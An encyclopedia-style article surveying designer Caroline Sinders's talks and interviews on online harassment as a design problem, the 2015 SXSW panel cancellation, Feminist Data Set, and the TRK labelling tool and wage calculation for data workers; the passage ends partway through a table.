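# Caroline Sinders's talks and interviews on feminist AI and platform harms

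## Caroline Sinders and the record of talks and interviews

Caroline Sinders is a design researcher and artist who studies how online platforms and artificial intelligence systems affect the people most exposed to abuse. Since about 2015 Sinders has argued at conferences, in podcasts and in the press that online harassment is partly a failure of design, and that a feminist approach to AI would have to extend to how people build it. In the early talks Sinders asks what platforms could change. From 2017 Sinders turns to machine learning and to *Feminist Data Set*, an art project meant to apply feminist principles to each step of making an AI system. By 2023 Sinders doubts that anyone can make feminist technology under current economic conditions.

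### From photography to human rights research

Sinders trained as a photographer. *Caroline Sinders*, a biography for the Interaction Design Association's 2016 conference, lists a bachelor's degree in photography and imaging from New York University, with work on digital culture and large-format portraits. In *Embedding Community in Tech*, an interview with Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that supports research on technology, Sinders dates the degree to 2006–2010, a time of recession when phone cameras were starting to change photojournalism. Sinders then earned a master's degree from the university's Interactive Telecommunications Program, which mixes artists, engineers, journalists and teachers.

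Clay Shirky, who writes about how groups behave online, drew Sinders there and became Sinders's adviser. Sinders already liked to watch people use platforms in ways their makers had not planned. In *Caroline Sinders on how talking to people improves your work* (2018), Sinders told Köerner about a group on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, whose members used it to swap clothes. Sinders sees this kind of observation as close to the earlier training, because a photojournalist also has to learn about a setting before entering it and decide what counts as the truth of it. "I just don't use a camera anymore," Sinders said. In *Conversation with Caroline Sinders* (2024), Sinders told Hopkinson that photojournalism is journalism, journalism is research, and research is related to human rights.

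Sinders made video games as a graduate student, and so knew many of the people later attacked in Gamergate, a harassment campaign in that industry. Those acquaintances led Sinders to interview victims and visit the harassers' forums. In *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot, Sinders recalls doing much of this research outside working hours while employed at IBM Watson, IBM's artificial intelligence business. Sinders's job there was design research on software that processes human language. A fellowship from BuzzFeed and the arts organisation Eyebeam let Sinders combine the two interests by prototyping a machine-learning system against harassment.

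By January 2018 Sinders was working on the Anti-Harassment Tools team of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The foundation had created the job around Sinders's research. A reporter had sent the team some of that research, and a series of interviews followed. Sinders argued for hiring an ethnographic design researcher, who watches and talks to the people using a system, rather than a data analyst.

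Two fellowships broadened Sinders's work. At the Mozilla Foundation, the charity that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, Sinders spent 2018–2019 working on AI and on interfaces that trick users, and designed TRK, a data labelling tool with a wage calculator. A later residency at the Harvard Kennedy School dealt with platform design and the harassment of journalists. In *Caroline Sinders Wants to Design Online Spaces for Safety*, an episode of internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman's podcast Reimagining the Internet, Sinders described the residency as an attempt to replicate studies that social media companies were presumably running in private.

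Sinders had also founded Convocation Design + Research by 2019, when re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, listed Sinders as a speaker. It was then an agency for machine learning, user research and design for the public good. Now called Convocation Research + Design, it has moved towards advocacy and direct help. FOSDEM's *caroline sinders* (2026), a biography for a Brussels meeting of open-source developers, describes it as a human rights research and technology lab, with Sinders as co-founder and executive director. The lab gives free emergency support to people facing online harassment. Sinders told Siegel Family Endowment that "machine learning design researcher", the title at the head of most of the older biographies, now "feels a bit outdated".

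### Terms that recur in the talks

Intersectional feminism examines how sexism combines with racism, class and other forms of disadvantage. Sinders credits the idea to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. *Artist Caroline Sinders on Feminist Data*, an interview with Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, gives the example that people treat a Black trans woman differently from a white cis (non-trans) woman, so a feminism that treats all women alike will fail some of them.

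Gamergate was an online harassment campaign against women and others in video games. It began in August 2014, after a former boyfriend of the game designer Zoë Quinn published a long attack on Quinn. Participants said they were defending ethics in games journalism, but their targets received rape threats and some fled their homes. The critic Anita Sarkeesian repeatedly faced bomb threats at speaking events. Sinders told The Good Robot that these events happened in 2013, a year too early, perhaps because Sinders treats the campaign as the end of a longer quarrel over who games are for.

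Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. Sinders told Hopkinson that almost no platform had a rule against doxxing in 2012 and 2013, but that such rules are now common.

At a platform company, trust and safety is the work of setting rules on abuse and acting on reports. When a user reports a threatening message, someone has to compare it with the rules and decide whether to remove it, suspend the sender or do nothing. Some companies keep content moderators separate from the trust and safety team, and Wikimedia relies heavily on volunteers.

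The machine learning pipeline is the series of steps for building an AI system: collecting data, cleaning and labelling it, choosing and training a model, and putting the model into a product. Zuckerman's example, from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, is a program that recognises hot dogs. People tag pictures as "hot dog" or "not hot dog", often for a small fee per picture, and the model learns from the tags. Sinders also includes checking the model for bias, according to Silicon Republic's *How this machine learning researcher brings art and data together* (2022).

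### Dates and venues

Several of the interviews are undated, but their contents indicate roughly when they took place. Sinders spoke to Waag after leading a workshop at its Transformer Summit "last September", and referred to reports that Instagram harms the self-esteem of teenage girls. Those reports became major news in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research, so the interview is most likely from early 2022. The conversation with Siegel Family Endowment took place in the last weeks of 2024, because the American election was over, Elon Musk had yet to take up his role in government, and Sinders was planning projects for "next year". Zuckerman's podcast dates from 2021, since Jillian York's book *Silicon Values*, published that year, was new at the time. The Good Robot recorded its episode in 2023, which Sinders mentions as the current year. Silicon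 Republic's article is dated 27 July 2022.

The festival record is more uneven. re:publica's *#rp19 speaker Caroline Sinders presents her "Feminist Data Set"* (2019) mentioned her 2017 keynote on the difficulties of using AI against online abuse and announced that she would return to the Berlin conference with the newer project. Sinders's *The Experimental Future* (2018) announced a talk at the Web Directions Summit on whether and when designers should use AI, blockchain or connected devices. IDAH's *Feminist Data Set Workshop* (2019) announced a two-hour session at Indiana University, and KIKK's *Caroline Sinders* announced a 2021 talk at a Belgian festival on data as a form of protest. Another workshop, Sinders's *Creative Research and Building Feminist Data*, is undated, but SCDS's *How to Create Feminist Data* offers part of its teaching as a video with discussion questions.

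Sinders had two sessions at Mozilla's 2023 festival. MozFest's *Sender Unknown* (2023) was a workshop with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, on how the design of encrypted messaging apps can lead people to compromise their own security. Three days later, according to Superbloom's *Join us at MozFest 2023!* (2023), Sinders and Natalie Cadranel were to present a curriculum for designers who build tools for vulnerable communities. Gray Area Festival's *Caroline Sinders* lists her as a 2022 speaker but gives no session title.

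Sinders's most recent talks were at FOSDEM. FOSDEM's *caroline sinders* (2025) lists a short practical talk on user research. The next year, in *Designing For Trust and Safety In the Age of Predatory Technology*, Sinders discussed safety on platforms whose founders, in her view, impose their own ideas of it. A recording of the talk is titled *designing for safety in the age of predatory tech* (Sinders, 2026).

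The earliest events on record include a presentation of the harassment research at Theorizing the Web (a conference on the internet and society) and a panel that the South by Southwest festival cancelled. There is no known festival page or recording for a talk at Eyeo, a Minneapolis festival of art and code, and the date of an interview in the design magazine PAGE has not been established.

| Date | Venue | Title or subject | Form | Record |
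|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | re:publica, Berlin | AI and online abuse | Talk (keynote) | Organiser's summary |
| 17 January 2018 | The Creative Independent, with Köerner | How talking to people improves your work | Press | Interview text |
| 2018 | Web Directions Summit | The Experimental Future | Talk | Abstract |
| 26 February 2019 | Indiana University (IDAH) | Feminist Data Set Workshop | Workshop | Abstract |
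| 2019 | re:publica, Berlin | Feminist Data Set | Workshop | Organiser's notice |
| 2021 | Reimagining the Internet | Designing online spaces for safety | Podcast | Audio and transcript |
| 2021 | KIKK, Belgium | Feminist Data Set | Talk | Abstract |
| Probably early 2022 | Waag, Amsterdam | Feminist data | Press | Interview text |
| 27 July 2022 | Silicon Republic | Art and data | Press | Article with quotations |
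| 21 March 2023 | MozFest | Sender Unknown | Workshop | Abstract |
| 24 March 2023 | MozFest (Superbloom) | Centering human rights | Workshop | Abstract |
| 2023 (recorded) | The Good Robot | Gamergate, harassment and feminist design | Podcast | Transcript |
| 22 May 2024 | Solutions Insights Lab, with Hopkinson | Human rights and design | Press | Edited transcript |
| November–December 2024 | Siegel Family Endowment | Embedding Community in Tech | Interview | Edited summary |
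| 2 February 2025 | FOSDEM, Brussels | Ecosystem mapping and user research | Talk | Programme entry |
| 1 February 2026 | FOSDEM, Brussels | Designing For Trust and Safety In the Age of Predatory Technology | Talk | Abstract, recording, machine captions |
| Undated | SCDS | Creative Research and Building Feminist Data | Workshop | Abstract and video |

### Speech as evidence

Most of this record is speech, often unscripted. It is good evidence of what Sinders argued and roughly when, but not of whether the argument is right. Sinders gives figures, in particular, from memory. Sinders told The Good Robot that a census in 2015 or 2016 had found women aged 18 to 24 to be the largest group of people playing video games, but did not name the census, and neither host asked. Sinders also distinguishes talking from publishing, and told Köerner that one reason for writing articles is that other researchers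 can cite them.

The interviewers were also mostly sympathetic to Sinders. Zuckerman introduced her as one of the world's leading experts on online harassment. Siegel Family Endowment's *Caroline Sinders* is an interview with one of the endowment's own research fellows. Kerry McInerney of The Good Robot came closest to challenging her, asking why she had started a project called *Feminist Data Set* if she thinks feminist technology is impossible under current structures.

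How reliably a phrase can be quoted as Sinders's own depends on how much the text has been edited. The two podcast transcripts keep the false starts and digressions of live talk. Hopkinson's interview is edited and condensed, and Siegel Family Endowment calls its question-and-answer text a summary, so an editor may have changed some of the wording. Abstracts are weaker evidence still of what was said, because organisers usually publish them beforehand. But the abstract is the safer guide to the first fourteen minutes or so of the 2026 FOSDEM talk. The automatic captions are mostly nonsense up to the point where Sinders discovered a fault with the recording, and they turn "predatory technology" in the talk's title into "military technology".

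## Online harassment as a design problem, 2015 to 2018

### The panel at South by Southwest

In the summer of 2015, Sinders proposed a panel called "Level Up: Overcoming Harassment in Games" for South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival held each March in Austin, Texas. The other speakers were Katherine Cross, a sociologist who studied harassment in games, and Randi Harper, a developer whose Good Game Auto Blocker let Twitter users block many Gamergate supporters at once. According to the festival's listing, which did not mention Gamergate, the panel would discuss research data and interfaces that would help people report and curb abuse.

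SXSW let the public vote proposals up or down on its website. In August users of Kotaku in Action, a Gamergate forum on Reddit, began a thread about "Level Up" and two other panels. They denied organising a raid on the vote and wrote that anyone could take part. Sinders told Autostraddle, an online magazine for queer women, that they were clearly trying to sink the panels. She attributed this to who was involved, since one of the other two panels, with the game developer Brianna Wu, was about virtual reality. SXSW's staff told the speakers that public votes made up only 30 per cent of the decision and advised them to keep promoting the panel. Supporters then began a rival upvoting campaign.

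Sinders saw SXSW's downvote itself as a design mistake. Unlike voters in a referendum on a single question, who need a "no" option, SXSW's voters were choosing among about 3,000 proposals and could vote for the ones they liked. The downvote only gave people who would never attend the festival a way to push a panel down the list.

In early October SXSW told Sinders it had accepted the panel. About two weeks later Sinders learned that it had also accepted "SavePoint: A Discussion on the Gaming Community", which Gamergate supporters had organised. Osworth, a friend who interviewed Sinders for Autostraddle again that month, published a detailed account of what followed. Sinders emailed the festival to ask about security and explain the downvoting campaign. A staff member replied that SXSW valued a diversity of voices and that a conference where everyone agreed would be boring. Sinders asked again,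 this time about keeping order during audience questions, and passed on an allegation that one SavePoint speaker had a history of following women at conferences and photographing them. According to Fort Worth Business Press' *SXSW cancels two panels after threats*, Sinders also wanted to agree on a "safe word" that speakers could use if an audience member misbehaved.

On 26 October SXSW cancelled both panels. In an email to Sinders, which Motherboard published, the organisers wrote that they prided themselves on welcoming diverse people and ideas but also had to keep discussion civil and safe. They said they had received "numerous threats of violence" about the panel. Sinders had not known of any threats, and SXSW did not describe them.

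The organisers had been willing to address Gamergate before. Fortune (2015) pointed out that they had covered it in March 2015 without incident. They were also responsible for attendees' safety. Critics said they should have guarded the panels instead of cancelling them. LAist reported that Wu had spoken at much smaller conventions that received bomb threats, where the organisers searched the venue and provided security. BuzzFeed and Vox Media threatened to withdraw from the festival.

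Hugh Forrest, the director of SXSW Interactive, apologised on 30 October. The Christian Science Monitor's *SXSW summit wades into volatile online harassment debate* quotes him as writing that the cancellations had unintentionally sent the message that SXSW "not only tolerates online harassment but condones it". He announced a day-long Online Harassment Summit that would include both panels. The "Level Up" speakers had not known that SavePoint would take part, and Texas Public Radio's *SXSW announces day long harassment summit* (2015) reported the same day that they were withdrawing. They did not ask SXSW to drop SavePoint. Harper was content for Gamergate supporters to speak in the gaming programme, and Sinders told Osworth that a panel on journalism belonged where people interested in journalism would find it. Sinders had also wanted SXSW to offer SavePoint's speakers the same protection.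 GameQoL's *SXSW Harassment Panel Cancellation* reports that on 13 November SXSW moved SavePoint back to its original slot and kept "Level Up" in the summit.

SavePoint's organiser, Perry Jones, presented it as a moderate panel. Jones told The Austin Chronicle that his group, the Open Gaming Society, tried to be neutral, agreeing with Gamergate about creative freedom and a more ethical games press but disagreeing with the movement's "more extremist parts". He denied that SavePoint was a reply to "Level Up", which he said he had not known about. Shireen Mitchell, the founder of Stop Online Violence Against Women, had proposed one of the other panels in the Reddit thread. She answered that SavePoint could not count as balance because its organisers had submitted it only after the attacks began. Jones said it was submitted in late August, which supports Mitchell's order of events but does not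 establish what Jones knew.

The summit took place on 12 March 2016 and had 15 panels. Sinders dyed her hair before travelling and avoided tweeting where she was going. *Security Tight at SXSW Harassment Seminars* (Morris, 2016) described bag searches and a heavy police presence at a hotel about a mile from the centre of the festival. The police reported no incidents. SXSW was evidently able to protect the discussion after all, but only by holding it far from the main crowd.

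### Public by default

Sinders repeatedly insisted that "Level Up" was "a design talk". The argument behind it starts with scale. Sinders told Autostraddle that designers built the early social networks as if for a small town and did not rebuild them when the town became a very large city. They also did not build in consent. Offline, people can usually see who is listening and can join or leave a conversation, but on a social network the default settings largely determine who may approach whom. In *Designing Consent into Social Networks*, a talk at the New York research institute Data & Society, Sinders (2015) asked whether "systems consent on our behalf". Sinders spoke on the subject at a designers' conference in Helsinki in early 2016. The practical problem in the abstract, in IxDA's *Designing Consent* (2016), is what a network would look like if its designers put safety ahead of ease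 of use but kept the platform's character.

Sinders made the fullest version of the argument in *Designing Civility*, a talk from shortly after the American election of November 2016. It compared online conversations to four places. In a town hall, speakers cannot know everyone who is listening. A front porch feels private, but people walking past can hear. In a living room everyone can see everyone else, and the bedroom is for the most intimate talk. Sinders argued that Twitter is a town hall that its designers have made to feel like a front porch. A user with few followers writes as if only those followers will see the post, although anyone can read and answer it.

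After two years of studying Gamergate, Sinders thought its supporters took advantage of this confusion. On Reddit, people who post on a public board generally want a discussion. Gamergate supporters brought that assumption to Twitter and treated anyone with a public account as willing to debate every other user.

Sinders's main example was a tweet by Martin Shkreli, a businessman notorious for sharply raising the price of a drug that HIV patients use. Shkreli, who had well over 100,000 followers, quoted a tweet by an engineer at the publishing site Medium, mocked the engineer, and added that nobody else should do the same. In Sinders's view, Shkreli knew that the followers would respond with a dogpile, in which ten to hundreds of users target one person. Software that rates the emotional tone of messages would probably not have flagged Shkreli's tweet, and it broke no Twitter rule. The engineer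 could not turn off replies and had to report abusive tweets one by one. Blocking Shkreli would not have stopped him from quoting the engineer's tweet through its web address.

A case like this is hard to deal with by punishment alone. To suspend someone, a platform needs a message that breaks a rule, but much of the harm in a dogpile comes from the number of messages. A setting that limits how many strangers can reach one person works before the messages arrive and doesn't require proof of what Shkreli intended. Sinders argued that design affects how far abusive people's voices carry. She did not expect it to do much about misogyny or racism, which are "deeply entrenched in our society".

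### Changes to the interface

Most of Sinders's proposals for Twitter would have let users decide who could contact them. In the 2015 interview with Autostraddle, Sinders suggested tweets that people could share but not answer or quote. *Designing Civility* included a wireframe, a rough sketch of a screen, with three more settings:

- Let the followers of a user's followers write to that user, on the theory that friends of friends are fairly safe.
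- Stop accounts with fewer than a chosen number of followers from tweeting at, mentioning or following the user.
- Do the same for accounts younger than a chosen number of months.

Sinders wanted to shut out accounts less than a month old because Gamergate supporters would immediately open a new account when a target blocked them. The setting could make harassment slower and more laborious, but a patient group could open accounts in advance. By Sinders's own estimate, some of the harassers' spare accounts were already at least eight months old, so they would have got through. The setting would also have shut out harmless newcomers.

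Other proposals would have told users more about their audience. Twitter could show how many followers and how many strangers were looking at a post, and let the author choose an audience for each post instead of making the whole account public or private. Sinders noted that Periscope, a live-video app, already offered a similar choice. For online games such as *World of Warcraft*, Sinders imagined something like the invitation-only channels of the chat program Slack, so players could switch off chat with most strangers. Sinders admitted that this would change the game substantially and offered it as an idea to prototype.

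For Facebook, Sinders used an exercise about a photograph of four people. Someone in the picture could remove their own name tag, but only the person who posted it could take it down. Someone who reports that the picture makes them uncomfortable may be afraid of losing a job or upsetting their family, or may feel unsafe. The picture may show women drinking, or a woman in a gay bar who has not come out. Sinders's reporting form would list such reasons, and one possible response would be to hide the photograph from people outside the immediate circle of friends. Sinders then objected that Gamergate supporters could use the same form to report every picture Anita Sarkeesian posted. Sinders still thought the idea a useful starting point, because it makes designers consider both the person who needs help and the person who would abuse the tool.

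Sinders also spent six weeks in the summer of 2016 with the Coral Project, a Mozilla initiative to improve newspaper comment sections, and drew screens for the *Washington Post*. One was a word filter, because journalists of colour were receiving racial slurs and had to delete them by hand. In others, commenters would have to reread any comment that nobody could reply to before posting it, and sign in again to message the editors. These brief delays were meant to stop some impulsive abuse.

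Sinders preferred word filters that users set for themselves. Citing BuzzFeed's reporting, Sinders described a Twitter team that built an algorithm to filter out one obscene word. The word is much more offensive in the United States than in Britain, so a filter for everyone would have removed a lot of ordinary British conversation. A personal list avoids that problem, but it doesn't help when people join a dogpile without using offensive words.

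*Designing Civility* does not report a trial of any of these changes. The evidence for them comes from interviews with victims and observation of harassers, which is good evidence of where the existing tools failed but much weaker evidence that the new ones would work.

### Free speech and the right to opt out

Americans who discuss online harassment soon raise freedom of speech. Sinders quoted Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter, calling regulation a threat to free speech, and took the remark to be about measures against harassment. In *Online Harassment*, a talk at The Conference in Sweden in August 2016, Sinders (2016) replied that people may be "dicks on the internet", but others "should have the choice to opt out". A filter on the receiving end gives them that choice without stopping the speaker from publishing. Sinders made the same point in *Designing Civility*, saying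 that Donald Trump's supporters had as much right as anyone to be online and to talk.

At the SXSW summit, Harper answered the objection with a comparison to spam. People had once called junk email filters a violation of free speech too, Harper said, and technology companies had taken a long time to see their value. The comparison works well for unwanted messages to one person, but less well for Wu's proposal to ban harassers' internet addresses, which would keep people off the platform altogether.

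The right to opt out is also limited because someone who filters out a post containing their home address stops seeing it, but everyone else still does. Nor does filtering prevent swatting, in which a hoaxer reports a false emergency so that armed police go to the victim's house. Sinders had written about a SWAT team arriving at her mother's home. Platforms need rules for such cases and people to enforce them, but Sinders found the rules hard to write. A flat ban on doxxing might protect officials of an authoritarian government whom activists had good reason to expose. Sinders also did not trust platforms to resist governments, saying that Twitter had removed Turkish journalists' accounts at President Erdoğan's request when they had only criticised him.

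### Context that software misses

Sinders made a related argument about how Facebook resurfaces old posts. She gave the lecture *When algorithms fail in our personal lives* on 30 December 2015 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hackers' conference. It grew out of cases in which Facebook had reminded parents of a child's death or shown people pictures of a former partner. Sinders wrote in the abstract that Facebook can register that someone has removed a relationship status, but has no button or algorithm for a break-up.

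Sinders's answer was a piece of performance art, the "Social Media Break Up Coordinator". Clients would sign a contract and pay Sinders to go through their accounts with them. Sinders would untag photographs, mute the former partner's friends and draft neutral messages explaining why the client was unfriending someone. Sinders would also delete the former partner's number from the client's phone and keep it for an agreed period. Sinders's hypothesis was that this work needs a person because an algorithm cannot understand the context. That was a strong claim about all future software, but better software would not remove the whole difficulty, because a platform cannot allow for a bereavement that nobody has reported.

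By 2017 Sinders was asking whether software could learn some of this context. According to the TIB AV-Portal abstract for *Emotional Trauma, Machine Learning and the Internet*, her re:publica keynote that year covered both collections of emotional data for machine learning and transparent, open systems that platforms would create with their users.

After *Designing Civility*, Sinders explained that a model that detects harassment needs examples of both abuse and harmless talk. Jigsaw, a Google think tank, was training one on material from Wikipedia. Sinders said it recognised "flamboyant harassment" but had more trouble when people padded the same abuse with extra words or slang. Sinders suggested that this was partly because nobody had assembled a "feminist data corpus" of the kind of conversation a community might want. The idea for such a corpus soon led to *Feminist Data Set*.

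Whoever labels the examples also decides what counts as harassment. In the abstract of a related talk, Sinders objected that the makers of a system usually set its norms without its users, and asked whether users could help decide what counts. People who receive abuse often know the slang and history behind a message, so their labels could improve the data. But they may disagree, and an open system lets organised groups try to sway the result by voting, as Kotaku in Action had at SXSW.

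In December 2018, Sinders argued on The Vergecast, the podcast of the technology news site The Verge, that human moderators also have too little context. The Verge's *The history of online harassment before and after Gamergate with Caroline Sinders* (2018) introduces harassment as a problem already well under way in the 1990s. Sinders had earlier traced it further back, to Internet Relay Chat, a system of public chat rooms that began in 1988. By Sinders's account, the system had its first fight by 1990, two years before the first text message.

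The episode covered better designs for Twitter and Facebook, including the screens their moderators use. Drawing partly on leaked information, Sinders said that moderators had under ten seconds per decision, quotas to meet and a checklist to memorise, and that their tools often showed too little for them to understand what they were looking at. A moderator who sees only one post from a coordinated campaign may find nothing wrong with it. Sinders called the conditions almost a human rights violation and proposed redesigning the tools. Better screens could show a post alongside the others that arrived with it, but moderators would still need time to read them, which depends on the quotas.

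## Feminist Data Set and the paid work behind AI, from 2017

Around the 2016 election, Sinders tracked a number of Gamergate's supporters as they moved into the American far right, and soon needed to study something other than harassment and white supremacy. Sinders told The Good Robot that *Feminist Data Set* began in 2017 as a "palate cleanser". It was supposed to be a very short project, and Sinders was still excited then about what AI might do.

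The idea nevertheless came out of the harassment research. During the BuzzFeed and Eyebeam fellowship, Sinders had compiled a dictionary of the disguised hateful language that the alt-right used on social networks. In Schloss-Post's *Building a Feminist Data Set for a Feminist AI*, a proposal for an online arts residency, Sinders recalls realising that the dictionary's structure could capture enough hate speech to train a machine learning system, and wondering what a data set made to counteract it would contain. One warning was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to repeat neo-Nazi ideas.

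At this stage Sinders thought of the data set as a remedy for biased models. She thought that to remove bias, someone had to turn the removal into a "thing", a body of text that could "teach or sway the algorithms". In January 2019, re:publica still told visitors that the project aimed to change machine learning systems by feeding the data set into them.

### How a workshop runs

The first workshop took place in October 2017 at SPACE, an arts organisation in London. People brought things they considered feminist, including Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (an essay that uses the cyborg to question fixed ideas of gender), lyrics by the musician Peaches, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. They first had to agree on what they meant by feminism, and discussed what "intersectional" should mean for the group. Then they wrote ideas on sticky notes and sorted them into concepts, actions, ideologies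 and pieces of content. "Bossy" and "multitasking" went under actions. Words that nobody had managed to define, among them "virginity", "pretty" and "laws", went in a separate pile. Participants also debated how to label each text and whether it belonged. By the end they had chosen dominance as their theme, limited the collection to certain periods since the late 1800s and written a short manifesto.

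Sinders kept to much the same procedure afterwards. Durusau (2018), in *The Feminist Data Set Project*, quotes the journalist Katharine Schwab's report on a session in which Sinders gave everyone five minutes to write notes before the group sorted them. On one note, someone asked whether there was a feminist programming language. Durusau adds that each person's suggestions depend partly on what others in the room have already said, and that this happens whenever people make data, though it is easy to see in the workshop.

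For the 2019 workshop in Berlin, re:publica invited people to bring text, images, sound and video, with Beyoncé's *Lemonade* as one example, and to reflect on the categories meant to capture feminism. Sinders later described the data as written text of any kind, which suits a chatbot better.

The library at McMaster University in Canada announced a four-hour version for 16 April 2021. The university's digital scholarship centre, SCDS, cut a session into teaching videos, probably this one. Judging by the reading list in SCDS's *References*, the videos begin with how computers process language and what data is. They then cover cases of harm, such as companies training facial recognition on photographs they had taken from the web without consent. Participants learn to collect feminist data only after that. In one discussion question, SCDS asks what constraints Sinders puts on the data set, and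 why.

This process is intentionally slow. Companies usually collect as much data as they can, but Sinders told Waag that the workshops gather "farm-to-table data" and that the data set becomes an archive. Sinders also wants people to treat data as a precious material, because at some point a person decided to generate or collect it.

### Who chooses the contents

Participants propose the texts for the data set. In *Chat Bots and Data Collection as Art and Political Protest*, Sinders takes the role of its "architect" and requires the material to be diverse, intersectional and open to the experiences of trans women and women of colour. After a workshop, the collection is reviewed to check whether it is too white, too North American, too academic or too colloquial.

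Even so, the data set came to contain more texts by white women and by cis women than by other writers, as Sinders admits in *Feminist Data Set*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. Sinders had foreseen part of the problem and never set a citation requirement, because publishers and scholars neglect writers of colour and trans writers. Search engines make their writing even harder to find, Sinders says in the Goethe-Institut's *How artists are hacking bias in algorithms*. Sinders eventually added a stricter rule that excludes new texts by white women unless the texts relate directly to the region where the workshop takes place.

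The rule is blunt, but an open invitation alone probably wouldn't have worked. Volunteers in a library or an art space tend to bring books that were easy to find, so someone has to ask for books that are harder to find. It matters more whether participants can change the limits. Sinders writes that each community adds its own requirements, such as software that disabled people can use, and that the project may end with separate findings for each workshop instead of one framework. That makes the project a poor definition of feminist data in general, but a more believable record of what particular groups wanted.

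The people who wrote the texts have less say than anyone. In the same essay, Sinders asks whether the makers of deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) got consent for the data they used, and whether they paid and credited its creators. The same questions apply to the song lyrics and books in *Feminist Data Set*, but Sinders does not address them there.

### The toaster and the pipeline

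Sinders's model for the project is *The Toaster Project*, in which the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an ordinary electric toaster from raw materials. He smelted iron ore, made his own plastic, and ended up with a misshapen object that technically worked. Sinders told Reimagining the Internet that a corner shop sells a toaster for $15 or $20. Making one by hand shows how much mining, manufacturing and labour go into a product sold at that price. Sinders set out to rebuild a machine learning system in the same spirit, asking of "every small screw" where it came from and who made it.

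With software, that question soon leads to labour. Sinders would eventually have to hire people to clean the data or help train the model, and then decide what a fair workplace was. Sinders asked Zuckerman to suppose that the output is equitable: "what if the process of building it was not equitable?" Discussions of harm in machine learning tend to focus instead on the input data and the predictions.

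If a company paid people $2 an hour to label photographs and the finished model recognised every group of faces equally well, an audit of the model's errors would find nothing wrong. In Sinders's view, the system would still be unfair, because the labellers deserve decent treatment however accurate the model is. Labour law often doesn't protect these workers. Platforms treat them as independent contractors, so minimum wage laws do not apply, according to The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*. This weakens the objection that low pay is a matter for labour law, though one could still object that "fair AI" becomes too broad to measure if it covers wages. Well-paid people can also apply sexist labels, so anyone who accepts Sinders's argument has to check both the process and the output.

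Feminist Data Set got its name because Sinders's original question was about data. Over the next few years, Sinders told The Good Robot, the question became what feminism means at every step of the pipeline, and today Sinders might call the project "intersectional ML", for machine learning. Sinders attributes the change to working more on policy and seeing how policy, design and technology have to fit together. The question also came to include how a company uses the model in a product and what redress people have when it harms them.

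The festival abstracts don't help date the change. KIKK's *Feminist Data Set*, for the 2021 talk, describes the project in almost the same words as re:publica's *AI is More Than Math*, which announced a 2019 talk. Both include the question of whether collecting data can be an artwork. But Sinders had certainly widened the question by 2020. In *Examining Human Labor Behind AI*, she applies it to every step, down to the appearance of a chatbot.

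Sinders was already interested in this labour in 2015, and asked colleagues at IBM where the training data for Watson came from. Sinders told The Nation that many of them did not know why anyone would ask, since their job was just to build the system.

### Labels for data and for the people who label it

Sinders could not find a platform for labelling the data that met the project's standard. Mechanical Turk and a competitor, CrowdFlower, underpaid their workers, so Sinders designed TRK instead. Mozilla Foundation's *TRK Wage Calculator* (2020) credits Cade Diehm with creative direction, Ian Ardouin Fumat with the programming and the studio Rainbow Unicorn with the graphics. For the research, Sinders interviewed more than a dozen gig workers and, according to Motherboard, spent about 40 hours doing tasks on Mechanical Turk. Motherboard also cites a New York University study in which 70 per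 cent of Mechanical Turk's workers were women, so their pay is an obvious subject for a feminist project.

Anyone who uploads a data set to TRK has to describe what it contains, who made it, when, and what it is for. The description also works as a warning about upsetting material. Labellers see a text-only preview and can accept or refuse the job. Those who accept can choose to add who they are and where they come from. TRK then puts this information in plain text at the top of the data set.

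Distributed Design's *TRK* gives the example of a collection of English-language poetry, made in 2018 with five people's help and intended for generating poems. Someone who opened the file years later could read why it was made. Sinders told Silicon Republic that a data set should carry a date because it may "expire one day". Harassment data seems especially likely to expire because the slang changes quickly.

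The model for these labels was *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They proposed that every data set come with a document explaining why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and which uses suit it. Researchers can easily leave such a document until last or never write it, whereas TRK prompts users for the main facts before labelling starts.

The labels are only as reliable as the answers, though, and a requester can describe the purpose of a data set misleadingly. Details about the labellers could help an auditor notice, for example, that five people from one country had labelled posts from twenty countries, but they might also identify someone in so small a group. Making the details optional reduces this risk, but labellers who provide them still cannot withdraw them from copies that other people have already made.

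### What a label should cost

TRK's website opens with the wage calculator, which has sliders for the number of tasks, the price per task and the time per task. Sinders had found that even clients who wanted to pay well were underpaying, because Mechanical Turk's interface did not relate the price to the time. Distributed Design gives the example of a job of 1,000 tasks at 4 cents each, which comes to $40 (its text incorrectly gives $400). At 20 seconds a task, the work takes more than five and a half hours and pays $7.20 an hour.

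Sinders explained to Zuckerman how her team calculated a fairer price. They started with a living wage of about $16 an hour in Seattle, which several newspapers had recommended. They chose the city because Amazon has its headquarters in Washington, the state with the highest minimum wage, a coincidence that Sinders called "pure poetry". People on Mechanical Turk earn nothing while they rest, so the team subtracted five minutes from every hour, a 45-minute lunch and another break, using McDonald's as a guide. That left about six and a half hours of paid work, so workers needed over $19 an hour to earn a full day's living wage. After timing themselves, the team settled on 20 seconds per task and a minimum price of about 11 cents.

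Sinders did not say exactly how long the whole day was. The following reconstruction assumes eight hours:

- 8 hours × $16 = $128 a day
- $128 ÷ 6.5 hours of labelling = $19.69 an hour
- $19.69 ÷ 180 tasks an hour = 10.9 cents a task

A nine-hour day would give 12.3 cents, so eight hours fits better. An example in The Nation supports the figure of six and a half hours. The magazine entered 32 cents for an image that takes two minutes, or $9.60 an hour, and the calculator returned a little under $63 a day, which is six and a half hours' pay.

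Wages in Seattle have risen a good deal since. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seattle's 2027 Minimum Wage* (2026) gives the current legal minimum as $21.30 an hour, and $22.14 from 1 January 2027. The same sum then gives:

| Hourly wage | Eight-hour day | Per hour of labelling | Per 20-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.00 (living wage in the podcast) | $128.00 | $19.69 | 10.9 cents |
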